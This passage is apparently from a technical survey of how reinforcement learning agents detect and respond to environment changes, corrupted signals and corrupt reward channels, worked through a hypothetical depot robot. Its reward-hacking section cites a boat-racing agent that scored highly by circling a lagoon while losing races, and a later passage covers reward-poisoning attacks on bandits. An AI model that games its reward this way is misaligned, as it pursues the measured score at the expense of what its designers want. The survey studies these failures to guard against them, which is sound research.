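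A detector can also monitor the agent's performance instead of predictions. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) proposes a detector that estimates what one reference policy would have earned in two batches of experience, using weights to correct for the different policies that collected them. This partly addresses the problem that an agent's own learning changes its data. The detector can find only changes that affect the agent's reward. After any alarm, the system clears the running averages that its training algorithm uses to set the size of each update.

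### Fine-tuning a single world model

A collection of models grows with every new situation. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, instead keep one world model and one policy and update both. They start from DreamerV3, an agent whose policy trains mostly on experience that its world model imagines. After the initial training, the model keeps predicting the next 15 observations and rewards, and the system later compares them with what happened. For one sensor reading $x$, the error at time $t$ is

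$$e_t = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i=1}^{15} |\hat{x}_{t+i} - x_{t+i}|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the prediction. The average of $e_t$ over all the sensor readings is the observation residual, and the same formula applied to rewards gives the reward residual. If either one moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, fine-tuning starts.

Averaging over 15 steps reduces the effect of an outlier but does not remove it. If a bump makes one of the depot robot's speed readings wrong by 0.3 metres per second, the averaged speed error rises by 0.02, and the bad reading stays in 15 successive averages. A lasting drop of 0.3 raises the averaged error by 0.3 once all 15 steps come after the change.

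Three standard deviations is a low threshold for a machine that checks it many times a second. If the residuals were independent and normally distributed, chance alone would trigger the rule in 0.27 percent of checks, or about every 19 seconds at 20 checks a second. Successive residuals share most of their data, so real false alarms would come in less frequent clusters. Domberg and Schildbach give no false-alarm rate.

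During fine-tuning, the robot keeps operating and trains only on experience from after the change. To decide when to stop, the system checks whether the residuals, the reward and three internal training signals have settled. These internal signals measure how well the world model predicts, how much the policy is still improving, and how accurately the agent estimates its long-run reward. No single signal is enough, because the policy trains inside the world model and can appear finished while the model is still wrong about the real world.

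| Machine | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, ten runs | A random joint's gear ratio halved | Walking again in under 10,000 steps, with slightly less reward |
| ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, nine runs | Three actuators in one hind leg slowed to a third of their speed | Steady gait after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes |
| Model car at one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to a real track | Stable after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and back to simulation-level reward after about 40,000 |
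| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | Settled after about 10,000 steps, driving slightly slower |

The four-legged robot also had a failed run, in which the training signals never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt. Domberg and Schildbach present this as evidence that the checks can distinguish success from failure. That is useful, but the checks identify a failure only after the robot has spent a long time acting on a policy that doesn't work.

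The socks made the car slip and sometimes spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 percent, yet the detector's observation residual barely changed. The error in the car's predicted turning rate jumped, but averaging it with the errors in the other readings hid the jump. Suppose the depot robot has 20 sensor readings, each with a usual error of 0.02. If one error triples to 0.06, the average rises only from 0.020 to 0.022. Monitoring each reading's error separately would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms. It could also help identify the cause. If the error rises for turning rate but not for wheel speed, the car has probably lost grip rather than motor power.

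Learning was the right response to every change in these tests. If the depot robot's speed sensor began to read 30 percent low, the same residual would rise and trigger the same fine-tuning. Because the system leaves out all earlier experience, the model would train only on the false readings, and the residuals would soon settle. The reward would also recover if it depended on measured speed, and the convergence checks would indicate success.

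### What to do with old experience

Agents such as DreamerV3 train on past transitions sampled from a replay buffer. Just after a change, nearly all of those transitions come from the old conditions. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) built a version of DreamerV3 that detects a change and then discards most of the old data.

The detector monitors the world model's dynamics loss. At each step the model predicts its own internal description of the situation from memory, then revises the description when the observation arrives. The dynamics loss measures the size of the revision. Yang found that the surprise on each fresh transition was too weak and noisy to use, so the detector reads the loss from training instead, once every 100 frames (steps of the simulator). It compares each value with the previous 100 or so and applies CUSUM:

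$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > 8$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the loss exceeds its recent average. Ignoring smoothing, a loss that jumps by three standard deviations and stays there adds 2.5 each time, so the alarm comes at the fourth value, or after about 400 frames. If $z_t$ never exceeds 0.5, the alarm never comes. The moving baseline keeps the agent's own gradual learning from causing false alarms, but it could also absorb the rise in loss as a motor slowly wears out. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

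After an alarm, the buffer shrinks from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000, while the model and policy stay unchanged. Yang compared this on a simulated walker with keeping all the data and with resetting the part of the world model that predicts what happens next. The table gives the mean return over three runs.

| Change | Frames since the change | Carry on | Reset the model | Discard old data |
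|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data helped the walker recover sooner than resetting the model, but both methods led to about the same final performance. In these runs, the response began at the exact moment of the change. When Yang used the detector to trigger the response under doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames late, with no earlier false alarm, and the walker recovered just as well. But when gravity rose by only half, the agent that continued without discarding its data recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded its data levelled off at about 716.

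A follow-up study explains why discarding can backfire. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that estimates one quantity from $n_o$ old readings and $n_f$ fresh ones. The old readings are off by $M$ because conditions have changed, and every reading has noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best weight to give the old data is

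$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1 + n_f/n_o + n_f M^2/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the depot robot has 1,000 old speed readings and 10 new ones, with a noise standard deviation of 0.15 metres per second. If the change slowed the robot by 0.3 metres per second, the old readings should get a weight of about 2 percent. If it slowed the robot by only 0.03, their weight should be 71 percent, because ten noisy readings give a worse estimate than a thousand slightly outdated ones.

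Yang and colleagues then compared an agent that trained on its full history with one that used only the latest 10,000 transitions, in five runs per condition. The table shows the mean return after the change.

| Condition of the simulated walker | Full history | Latest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 |
| One motor dead for good | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 |
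| No change | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data therefore works better when the loss of motor strength is permanent, while keeping them works better when the same loss comes and goes. The size of a permanent loss also mattered. Using the full history was better by 154 points when motors fell to 60 percent of their strength, but using recent data was better by 68 points when they fell to 50 percent.

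The short window lowered returns partly because it was applied all the time, including before the change. In a separate set of runs, clearing the buffer once, at the moment of a permanent change, gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for the constant window and 220 for the full history. When changes recurred, clearing the buffer once still gave a much lower return than keeping the full history (312 compared with 487).

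A buffer that kept a varied mix of old and new experience avoided most of this dilemma. On the walker, it did at least as well as the better of the two simple strategies in all three changing conditions, and lost 120 points when nothing changed. But on a second simulated robot, it gained less than the short window did after a permanent fault. Prediction error alone did not identify the outdated data. Giving less weight to transitions that the current model predicted badly helped little, with a return of 163 after the permanent loss of motor strength.

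Yang and colleagues also tried to make the choice automatic. Their selector uses commands and joint speeds to estimate how strongly the motors respond. It discards old data only if the estimated change is large and the older data are reliably the outdated ones. It picked the better strategy in 19 of 24 recorded runs, but it worked from complete recordings, so a robot could not yet use it live. Yang and colleagues write that detecting a change "does not determine what to do with older replay data." In the five runs where motor strength halved permanently, the detector always found the change one episode later, but the selector made the right choice in only three.

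### Recognising a task from the past

An agent that can tell old tasks from new ones doesn't have to relearn the old ones. SWOKS, the method in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2025), gives each stretch of experience a task label and keeps a separate policy for each label. It describes each moment by the action, the reward and the network's internal summary of the observation. It then uses the sliced Wasserstein distance to measure how far the latest 240 moments lie from an older set of 240. This distance is roughly the effort needed to move one cloud of points onto the other, averaged over many directions.

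SWOKS collects one such distance every 240 steps and uses a standard statistical test to compare the latest 125 distances with the 125 before them. Because the test runs repeatedly while the agent runs, some results will look significant by chance. Dick and colleagues reduce these false alarms by multiplying the older distances by 1.1 and requiring a p-value below 0.001. At that threshold, the two sets must differ by about a quarter, so roughly 31 of the latest 125 distances must be unusually large. Collecting 31 distances takes about 7,400 steps, or two minutes at sixty steps a second.

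After an alarm, the agent tries its stored policies one at a time, because the same task produces different data under different policies. If the test cannot distinguish a policy's new data from its old record, the agent reuses that policy's task label. If no policy matches, it creates a new label. It also restores a saved copy of the policy it was using, since training between the change and the alarm may have damaged it. This keeps new data from altering an old policy while still using them to train another. The agent leaves detection off for the first 50,000 steps of a new task, when rapid learning would look like a task change.

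In one benchmark, four tasks looked identical and differed only in where the reward was. SWOKS appeared to learn all four, while a single-network method could not maintain its performance. In a grid world with three tasks, SWOKS detected the third as new even though it never learned to solve it, and in one run it labelled the second task as the first without any loss of performance. The results depend on the correction factor. When it was set to 1.4 instead of 1.1, SWOKS labelled all four tasks in the first benchmark as the same one.

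Trying out old policies is harmless in a grid world, but a depot robot that tests its dry-floor policy to find out whether the floor is dry could slide into a wall.

Some newer systems have no separate alarm. *ε-WM* (2026) describes a robot world model with several internal experts that each use their own prediction errors to correct a fast-changing and a slow-changing state. The model relies more on the experts whose predictions fit the new conditions. It starts adapting as soon as a prediction fails, so there is no detection delay. But this means it adapts before it can tell a brief bump from a lasting change, although the slower states may limit the damage from one bad reading.

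### Surprise as an alarm

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection treats a mismatch with the training data mainly as a sign of danger. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, found the field's terminology muddled and proposed new definitions. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition probabilities. Generalized OOD detection means looking for either kind.

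The depot robot's failing speed sensor is a sensory anomaly, and the ice and the worn motor are semantic anomalies. These terms, like Khetarpal and colleagues' taxonomy, describe where a change occurs but don't determine the response. The detectors that Nasvytis and colleagues compared give one score for both kinds of anomaly.

Two of the earlier detectors use prediction errors much as the learning systems do. RIQN, which Danesh and Fern published in 2021, forecasts the next several observations and scores the difference between the forecast and the actual observations, a measure similar to Domberg and Schildbach's residual. PEDM uses an ensemble of networks to predict one step ahead.

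Nasvytis and colleagues argue that such detectors miss errors that persist from one reading to the next, like those from a smudge on a camera lens. To test this, they trained agents with random noise already present. At a random moment, they made the noise depend on its own past:

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\phi$ sets how much noise carries over from the previous step, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. The overall size of the noise stayed the same, so a model that checked only the size of its one-step errors had little to detect.

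DEXTER treats the last ten observations as a time series. For each sensor reading it computes hundreds of features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. These features are then scored by an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the training data, in which an unusual example needs few splits to end up alone. A version called DEXTER+C adds up the scores with CUSUM and halts the agent when the total reaches a threshold, chosen so that about 1 percent of normal episodes would raise an alarm.

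In the simplest test, where the observations were only noise, DEXTER scored a random step after the change higher than a random step before it 89 percent of the time. PEDM did so 51 percent of the time, which is close to chance. DEXTER+C detected the change after 20 steps on average, while a CUSUM version of PEDM never detected it within the 200-step limit. In tests on three simulated machines, DEXTER did best in 17 of 18 settings with correlated noise in the observations and in 11 of 12 with correlated noise in the dynamics.

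The ranking reversed for large, simple changes. When a strong constant force pushed the cart in CartPole, PEDM's version detected it after about one step, while DEXTER+C never detected it. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

Most of DEXTER's features turned out to be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced its 794 features per reading with two: the average of the last ten values and the similarity $k$ between the newest value $x_{10}$ and the nine before it.

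$$k = 1.5\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_{10} - x_i)^2\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls. Suppose it is 1 and the depot robot's readings have no noise.

| Last ten speed readings | Average | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Nine of 1.0, then one of 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| All 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

With both numbers, it is possible to tell a single low reading from a lasting drop. The isolation forest merges the two numbers into one anomaly score, which loses this distinction.

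DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. It matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with correlated noise in the observations and in 10 of 12 with noise in the dynamics. On the five older tests with severe changes to Reacher, a simulated arm, DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four. Aljaafari and colleagues found that neither of DEEDEE's features worked reliably alone.

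Both DEXTER and DEEDEE score observations without using the actions that led to them. If the depot robot learned to drive gently, its slower readings would look abnormal even on a dry floor. Such detectors suit an agent whose policy stays fixed and that stops when the alarm sounds. An agent that kept learning would need to retrain its detector along with its policy.

### An alarm without a threshold

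Most detectors need someone to choose a threshold, which is hard to do for changes that nobody has foreseen. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derive one from the world model itself. Their main experiments use DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Let $x$ be the current image, $h$ the model's memory of the past, $h_0$ an empty memory and $z$ the model's internal description of the situation. The system raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

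$$\begin{aligned} KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big] \;\le\;& KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big] \\ &- KL\big[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big] \end{aligned}$$

$KL$ measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first. The left side is the model's surprise, or how far its description moves when the image arrives. The right side is how much the image improves the description for a model with no memory. In familiar conditions, the model predicts well from memory and the surprise is small. If the three terms are 2, 10 and 3, the inequality holds because 2 is less than 10 − 3 = 7, and the detector raises no alarm. In strange conditions, the surprise grows and the image helps less. If the terms are 12, 14 and 9, the inequality fails because 12 is more than 14 − 9 = 5.

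The left side is the same quantity as Yang's dynamics loss, but Yang measures it on training batches, while Zollicoffer and colleagues compute it for each new observation. In Yang's system, a sustained rise makes the agent discard old data and keep learning. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their detector with the aim of halting the agent. They mention adaptation as another option but treat the choice between the two as out of scope.

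The experiments changed the rules or appearance of Atari games, small grid worlds and simulated robots, and ran 300 episodes in each altered environment. In unaltered environments, the new method's false positive rate was at most 1 percent, while RIQN's averaged 31 percent on Atari games and 28 percent on simulated robots. The new method immediately detected when cars became invisible in the game Freeway. It was slower on some physical changes, taking 52 steps to detect a slight disturbance to a cart and pole where RIQN took 6, but RIQN's false positive rate on that task was 68 percent. When the damping on a four-legged robot changed, the new method's scores were barely better than chance.

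A detector can also flag something ordinary because the agent has rarely seen it. In one grid world, the agent always walked through a door from left to right, so it rarely saw the back of the door. When it later started on the other side, the method flagged the back of the door as new. In the accompanying test, where the real novelty was a goal that no longer worked, accuracy rose from 49 to 91 percent after the agent had trained from both sides. Similarly, the depot robot might raise an alarm the first time it used a working lift.

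Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a permanent change, not a one-off error. But they apply their inequality to one observation at a time, and a single observation can't show whether a change will last. They measured the low false-positive rate in environments without temporary faults, so it doesn't show how the method would respond to one, such as a loose connector.

### The response is usually fixed in advance

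The table lists the methods by what they measure, when they act and what they do.

| Method | Statistic | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCD, Alegre and colleagues | How well each stored model fits | CUSUM score above a threshold | Switch to another model or add one |
| Canonaco and colleagues | Estimated return of a reference policy | CUSUM over repeated tests | Reset the training algorithm's averages |
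| Domberg and Schildbach | 15-step errors in observations and rewards | Three standard deviations from the rolling mean | Fine-tune on new data |
| Yang | Dynamics loss | CUSUM against a moving baseline | Discard old data and keep learning |
| Selector, Yang and colleagues | Change in motor response | Size of the change, and whether age identifies outdated data | Keep or discard old data |
| SWOKS, Dick and colleagues | Distance between recent and older data | Statistical test on the distances | Reload an old policy or start a new one |
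| *ε-WM* | Prediction errors of several experts | No separate alarm | Update at once |
| DEXTER+C, Nasvytis and colleagues | Hundreds of time-series features | CUSUM score above a threshold | Halt |
| DEEDEE, Aljaafari and colleagues | Average and similarity of recent readings | High anomaly score | Raise an alarm |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Surprise on each observation | Inequality fails | Raise an alarm and leave the response open |

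In most of these systems, the designer chose the response in advance, and the system doesn't infer it from the cause of the change. MBCD, SWOKS and the selector do choose between options, but all their options are ways of continuing to learn. None of the ten methods can decide to learn from readings caused by ice but reject those caused by a failing speed sensor. If both produced the same readings of 0.7, a system built to adapt would train on the sensor's false readings, and a system built to halt would keep the robot stopped until the ice melted.

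## Can learning theory separate a corrupted signal from a changed world?

A detector's designer usually decides in advance how the agent will respond to a surprise. Learning theorists make a similar decision when they choose an agent's benchmark. Those who study non-stationary learning treat new rewards as real, so a good agent keeps up with them. In corruption-robust learning, theorists assume instead that the world stays fixed while something alters the signals, so a good agent ignores the alterations.

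Suppose the depot robot has long received an average reward of 0.8 per delivery on route A and 0.5 on route B. The observed averages then swap for 100 deliveries before swapping back. Roadworks may have made A slow and B quick for a few days, or the computer that scores the deliveries may have mixed up the two routes.

| Robot's behaviour during the swap | Loss if the swap is real | Loss if the signal is corrupted |
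|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 30 | 0 |
| Switch to B | 0 | 30 |

Each loss of 30 is 0.3 per delivery over 100 deliveries. The robot's readings are the same in both cases, whichever route it takes, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. If it tosses a coin to choose its route before each delivery, its expected loss is 15 in either case. No rule can guarantee a lower expected loss, because any rule's expected losses in the two cases add up to 30.

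The choice of comparison policy determines which behaviour is right. Dynamic regret compares the robot with the best route under the current rewards, so staying with A counts as a mistake. The usual corruption-robust measure, which *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also uses, compares options by their true average rewards, not the corrupted rewards, so switching to B counts as a mistake.

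### A budget for corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a way to measure how much of the signal an adversary has altered. Later work often states it in terms of averages. If $\mu(a)$ is the true average reward of option $a$ and $\mu_t(a)$ is the altered average in round $t$, the total corruption is

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\mu_t(a) - \mu(a)|$$

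In the example, $C$ is 100 × 0.3 = 30. The total variation of the same rewards is 0.6, because it counts only the 0.3 jump at each end of the swap. Levy and colleagues similarly contrast corruption budgets, which measure departures from one fixed world, with their own budgets, which count lasting changes.

Duration therefore matters a great deal in one theory and very little in the other. The table shows three patterns over a million deliveries, and its last two columns give the order of regret that good algorithms of each kind can guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

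| Observed rewards | $C$ | Changes, $L$ | Corruption: $\sqrt{KT} + C$ | Non-stationarity: $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap lasting 100 deliveries | 30 | 2 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 separate swaps of one delivery each | 3,000 | 20,000 | 4,400 | 200,000 |
| One swap halfway through that never ends | 150,000 | 1 | 151,000 | 2,000 |

The two guarantees use different comparison policies, so a smaller number in the table does not mean a better agent. The table does show that corruption-robust learning handles many brief disturbances well, but that its guarantee becomes nearly useless after a lasting change. Non-stationary learning handles a lasting change well but copes poorly with many brief disturbances.

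Regret has to grow with $C$ because an adversary can use its budget to hide the best option. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves this by replacing rewards from the best option with ones that look like rewards from a worse option. Hiding A's lead of 0.3 uses 0.3 of the budget per delivery, so a budget of 30 lasts for 100 deliveries and can increase the robot's regret by up to 30.

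A small corruption budget $C$ also limits how much the choice between the two measures matters. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) notes that regret calculated from true rewards and regret calculated from corrupted ones differ by at most the order of $C$. If the scoring computer mixed up only three deliveries, the robot would lose at most about 1 by believing the wrong explanation.

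### Corruption in a full MDP

In an MDP, an adversary can also change which state follows an action. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) assumes that most episodes come from one fixed "nominal" MDP and that an adversary controls the rewards and transitions in the rest. The agent does not know the number of corrupted episodes, $C$.

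The corrupted episodes can all come at the start, when a standard learner does most of its exploring. If the scoring computer mixed up the routes in the robot's first week, the robot might stop taking route A and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Lykouris and colleagues therefore run several learners with different tolerances for corruption. The more tolerant learners correct the mistakes of the less tolerant ones, which find good actions quickly.

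An earlier regret bound multiplies the regret expected without corruption by $C+1$, where $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) instead adds a term based on the size of the corruption, and separates reward corruption, $C^r$, from transition corruption, $C^p$. If the adversary must act before seeing the agent's chosen policy, the added term is $(1+C^p)(C^p+C^r)$. If it can act afterwards, the term is $(C^p+C^r)^2$. With reward corruption of 100 and no transition corruption, the terms are 100 and 10,000 respectively.

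That difference matters even when nobody is attacking the robot. A loose connector, for example, may fail only when the robot drives fast over cobbles. Its errors then depend on the robot's current action, much as a well-informed adversary's would.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reached a bound of $\sqrt{T} + C$ for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, without knowing $C$. They run copies of a learner that each assume a different limit on the corruption. With a million episodes, the limits might start near 1,000 and double from there. The algorithm picks one copy at random for each episode, as in this simplified version:

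| Limit the copy assumes | Share of episodes | Corruption the copy should meet if the limit is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | At most about 512 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | At most about 512 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | At most about 512 |

A copy of the learner that assumes heavy corruption runs rarely, so it encounters only a small part of the corruption and can learn less cautiously than its limit suggests. If a copy with a low limit collects clearly less reward than one with a higher limit, its limit was probably too low, and the algorithm drops it and restarts with higher limits. This test depends on how far the data depart from one fixed world, and a real change can cause that departure just as corruption can.

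Wei and colleagues note that corruption is a special case of non-stationarity. In each corrupted episode, the world departs from the nominal MDP and then returns to it, which Lykouris and colleagues count as two switches. An algorithm for changing worlds can therefore handle corruption, but its guarantee is weaker. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes and a corruption of 100, again leaving out constants and all other quantities.

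| Approach | Form of the bound | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 111,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 11,000 |
| Non-stationary algorithm applied to corruption | $\sqrt{T} + C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 47,400 |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 1,100 |

The non-stationary bound is weaker because it must also cover changes that last. A corruption budget of 100 can reverse a gap of 0.3 between two routes for only about 333 deliveries in total, whereas a variation budget of 100 allows 333 reversals that could each last 3,000 deliveries. To prepare for these long reversals, the robot must keep testing the worse route and discounting its old data, which lowers its reward even if every disturbance is brief.

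### Algorithms that do not have to choose

When the data are ambiguous, an agent might aim to do well under both comparisons. Qian and Wei (2026) point out in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* that a fixed world with a few corruptions, each lasting several steps, can look exactly like a changing world. They therefore seek one algorithm with the best possible static regret, which suits the fixed world, and the best possible dynamic regret, which suits the changing one.

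The difficulty is deciding how often to try an option that seems bad. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a run has 100 periods of 100 rounds. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B usually gives 0 but may give 1 for part of a period. An agent that tries B in one round out of ten loses about 5 per period if B never improves. If B improves for 50 rounds, the agent detects this after about ten rounds and then gains an extra 0.5 per round for the other 40, or 20 in total. The gains from real improvements can therefore outweigh the losses from exploration, and a higher-level algorithm learns how often to explore.

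This works only if the environment fixes its rewards in advance. An adversary that reacts to the agent can make B good until the agent detects the change, then immediately make it bad again, so the agent loses reward by exploring and gains nothing. Qian and Wei prove that no algorithm can achieve both goals against such an adversary. Their positive result also requires noise-free rewards and a known number of changes.

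*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) removed both requirements. The algorithm starts with a slow learner and tests over many lengths of time whether some fixed option would have done better. When the evidence is strong enough, it restarts the learner at twice the speed. Its regret is near the best possible for every number of switches in the comparison policy, and the algorithm doesn't need that number as an input. But like META's guarantee, the bound has a large logarithmic factor, here the fourth power of $\log T$. With two options and a leading constant of 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the run reaches about 600 billion rounds.

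These algorithms limit the damage from not knowing which explanation is right, but they don't identify the right one. A static-regret guarantee on observed rewards holds for true rewards only with an added term of order $C$. For the robot with swapped rewards, that term is as large as the loss in dispute.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) models real changes and false readings together. One adversary chooses the true rewards, and another alters the readings after seeing the agent's action. Ordinary algorithms are vulnerable to false readings because they scale up rewards from rarely tried actions. If the robot takes route B once in 100 deliveries, the algorithm multiplies each reward from B by 100, so an error of 0.3 counts as 30. The new algorithm limits this effect and achieves regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$, where $d$ is the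 number of dimensions that describe an action. The corruption budget $C$ must be supplied in advance and cannot be determined from the readings alone.

Whether a change counts as "corruption" can depend on how the problem is described. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) considers safety constraints that vary over time and defines their "corruption level" as their distance from a fictitious fixed constraint, whether or not anyone tampered with them. If a depot changed its speed limits every week for good reasons, this measure would count the changes as corruption.

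### When the reward itself is wrong

Assuming a budget on total corruption excludes one of the most worrying cases, a reward signal that is wrong every time the agent does a particular thing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing agent that got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

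They model such cases with a corrupt reward MDP, which adds a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. If $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward in state $s$ and $F_s$ is the corruption function there, the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = F_s(\dot R(s))$$

Outside the lagoon, $F_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. Inside it, $F_s$ turns a low true reward $\dot R$ into a high observed reward $\hat R$. The agent sees only $\hat R$, but its regret depends on $\dot R$.

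Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for a class $\mathcal{M}$ that allows every true reward function and every corruption function. For any policy $\pi$, the worst-case regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi) \ge \frac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi)$$

Even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function changes so that the observations stay the same. Suppose the robot observes 0.8 on route A and 0.5 on route B. These readings could be correct, or they could come from the mirrored world, where the true rewards are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B and the scoring computer reports 1 minus the true reward.

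| Policy over 100 deliveries | True reward if the readings are correct | True reward in the mirrored world |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80 | 20 |
| Always B | 50 | 50 |
| Toss a coin each time | 65 | 35 |

Each row adds up to 100, so a policy that gains in one world loses the same amount in the other. Always choosing A has a regret of 0 in the first world and 30 in the second. Tossing a coin has a regret of 15 in both, half the worst-case regret of always choosing A.

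The theorem allows very strange kinds of corruption, most of which a designer could reasonably rule out, but some natural restrictions are not enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider environments where at most a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They prove that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it uses Bayesian reasoning to pursue the true reward. With ten potentially corrupt states, of which at most two are actually corrupt, the worst-case loss is 0.9 per step.

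Suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on a preferred one, where it observes a reward of 1. The same observations fit a world where that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that seemed worst has a true reward of 1. Only two states need to be corrupt. Because the agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, observations from other states cannot contradict the false reading.

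Even with only two corrupt states, an agent that stays in one of them for a million steps receives a million false rewards. The total error could reach 900,000, so a bound of $\sqrt{T}+C$ would give almost no protection. The robot's permanently failing speed sensor creates the same kind of problem if the robot's reward depends on measured speed.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that randomness can reduce the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If 100 states show a high reward and two of them are corrupt, an agent that picks one at random has a 2 percent chance of picking a corrupt one. An agent that looks for the highest reading may be much more likely to pick a corrupt state.

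### Getting the reward from somewhere else

The most useful remedy is information about a state's reward from outside that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. A person might review a recording of a delivery, for instance, or demonstrate a better route. They prove that the agent can learn the true reward function if it can reach every state and at least one of two conditions holds for each state's reward:

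- The agent can observe it from a state known to be safe from corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ states are corrupt.

The second condition guarantees that a majority vote is correct. Suppose the depot has three records of whether a parcel arrived on route A: the robot's scan, the customer's receipt and the gate camera's footage. If at most one is faulty, at least two are correct, so the majority is right. With only two records, the robot could still trust them when they agree, because at most one can be faulty, but it couldn't tell which was wrong when they disagree.

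Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for sensory errors that depend on where the agent is. It fits systematic human errors of judgement less well, because a reviewer who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake about every recording.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tested a method that learns how much to trust each expert who gives it feedback. The experiment was designed so that three experts were reliable and a fourth reversed some or all of their preferences. The method inverted the judgements of an expert who was consistently wrong and gave little weight to one who was wrong only some of the time. Its stabilised version found the correct solution in all 200 runs of each test, while the standard version did so in about 16 to 39 percent.

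Trusted feedback can also be available only occasionally and take resources to obtain. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees each action and reward before altering what the agent observes. The attacker can report a reward of zero for every option except a bad one. An efficient agent soon stops trying the other options, so in a run of $T$ rounds the attacker needs to alter only on the order of $\log T$ rewards to make the agent choose badly most of the time.

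An agent that can request verified rewards likewise needs few of them to counter the attack. Rangi and colleagues prove that on the order of $\log T$ verifications over $T$ rounds restore the best possible growth of regret, however much the attacker alters. When the agent can make only $B$ verifications and the attacker must act before seeing the agent's choice, the regret is about the smaller of the total corruption $C$ and $T/\sqrt{B}$. For example, if $C$ is 100,000 over a million rounds, 10,000 verifications reduce the order of the regret from 100,000 to 10,000.

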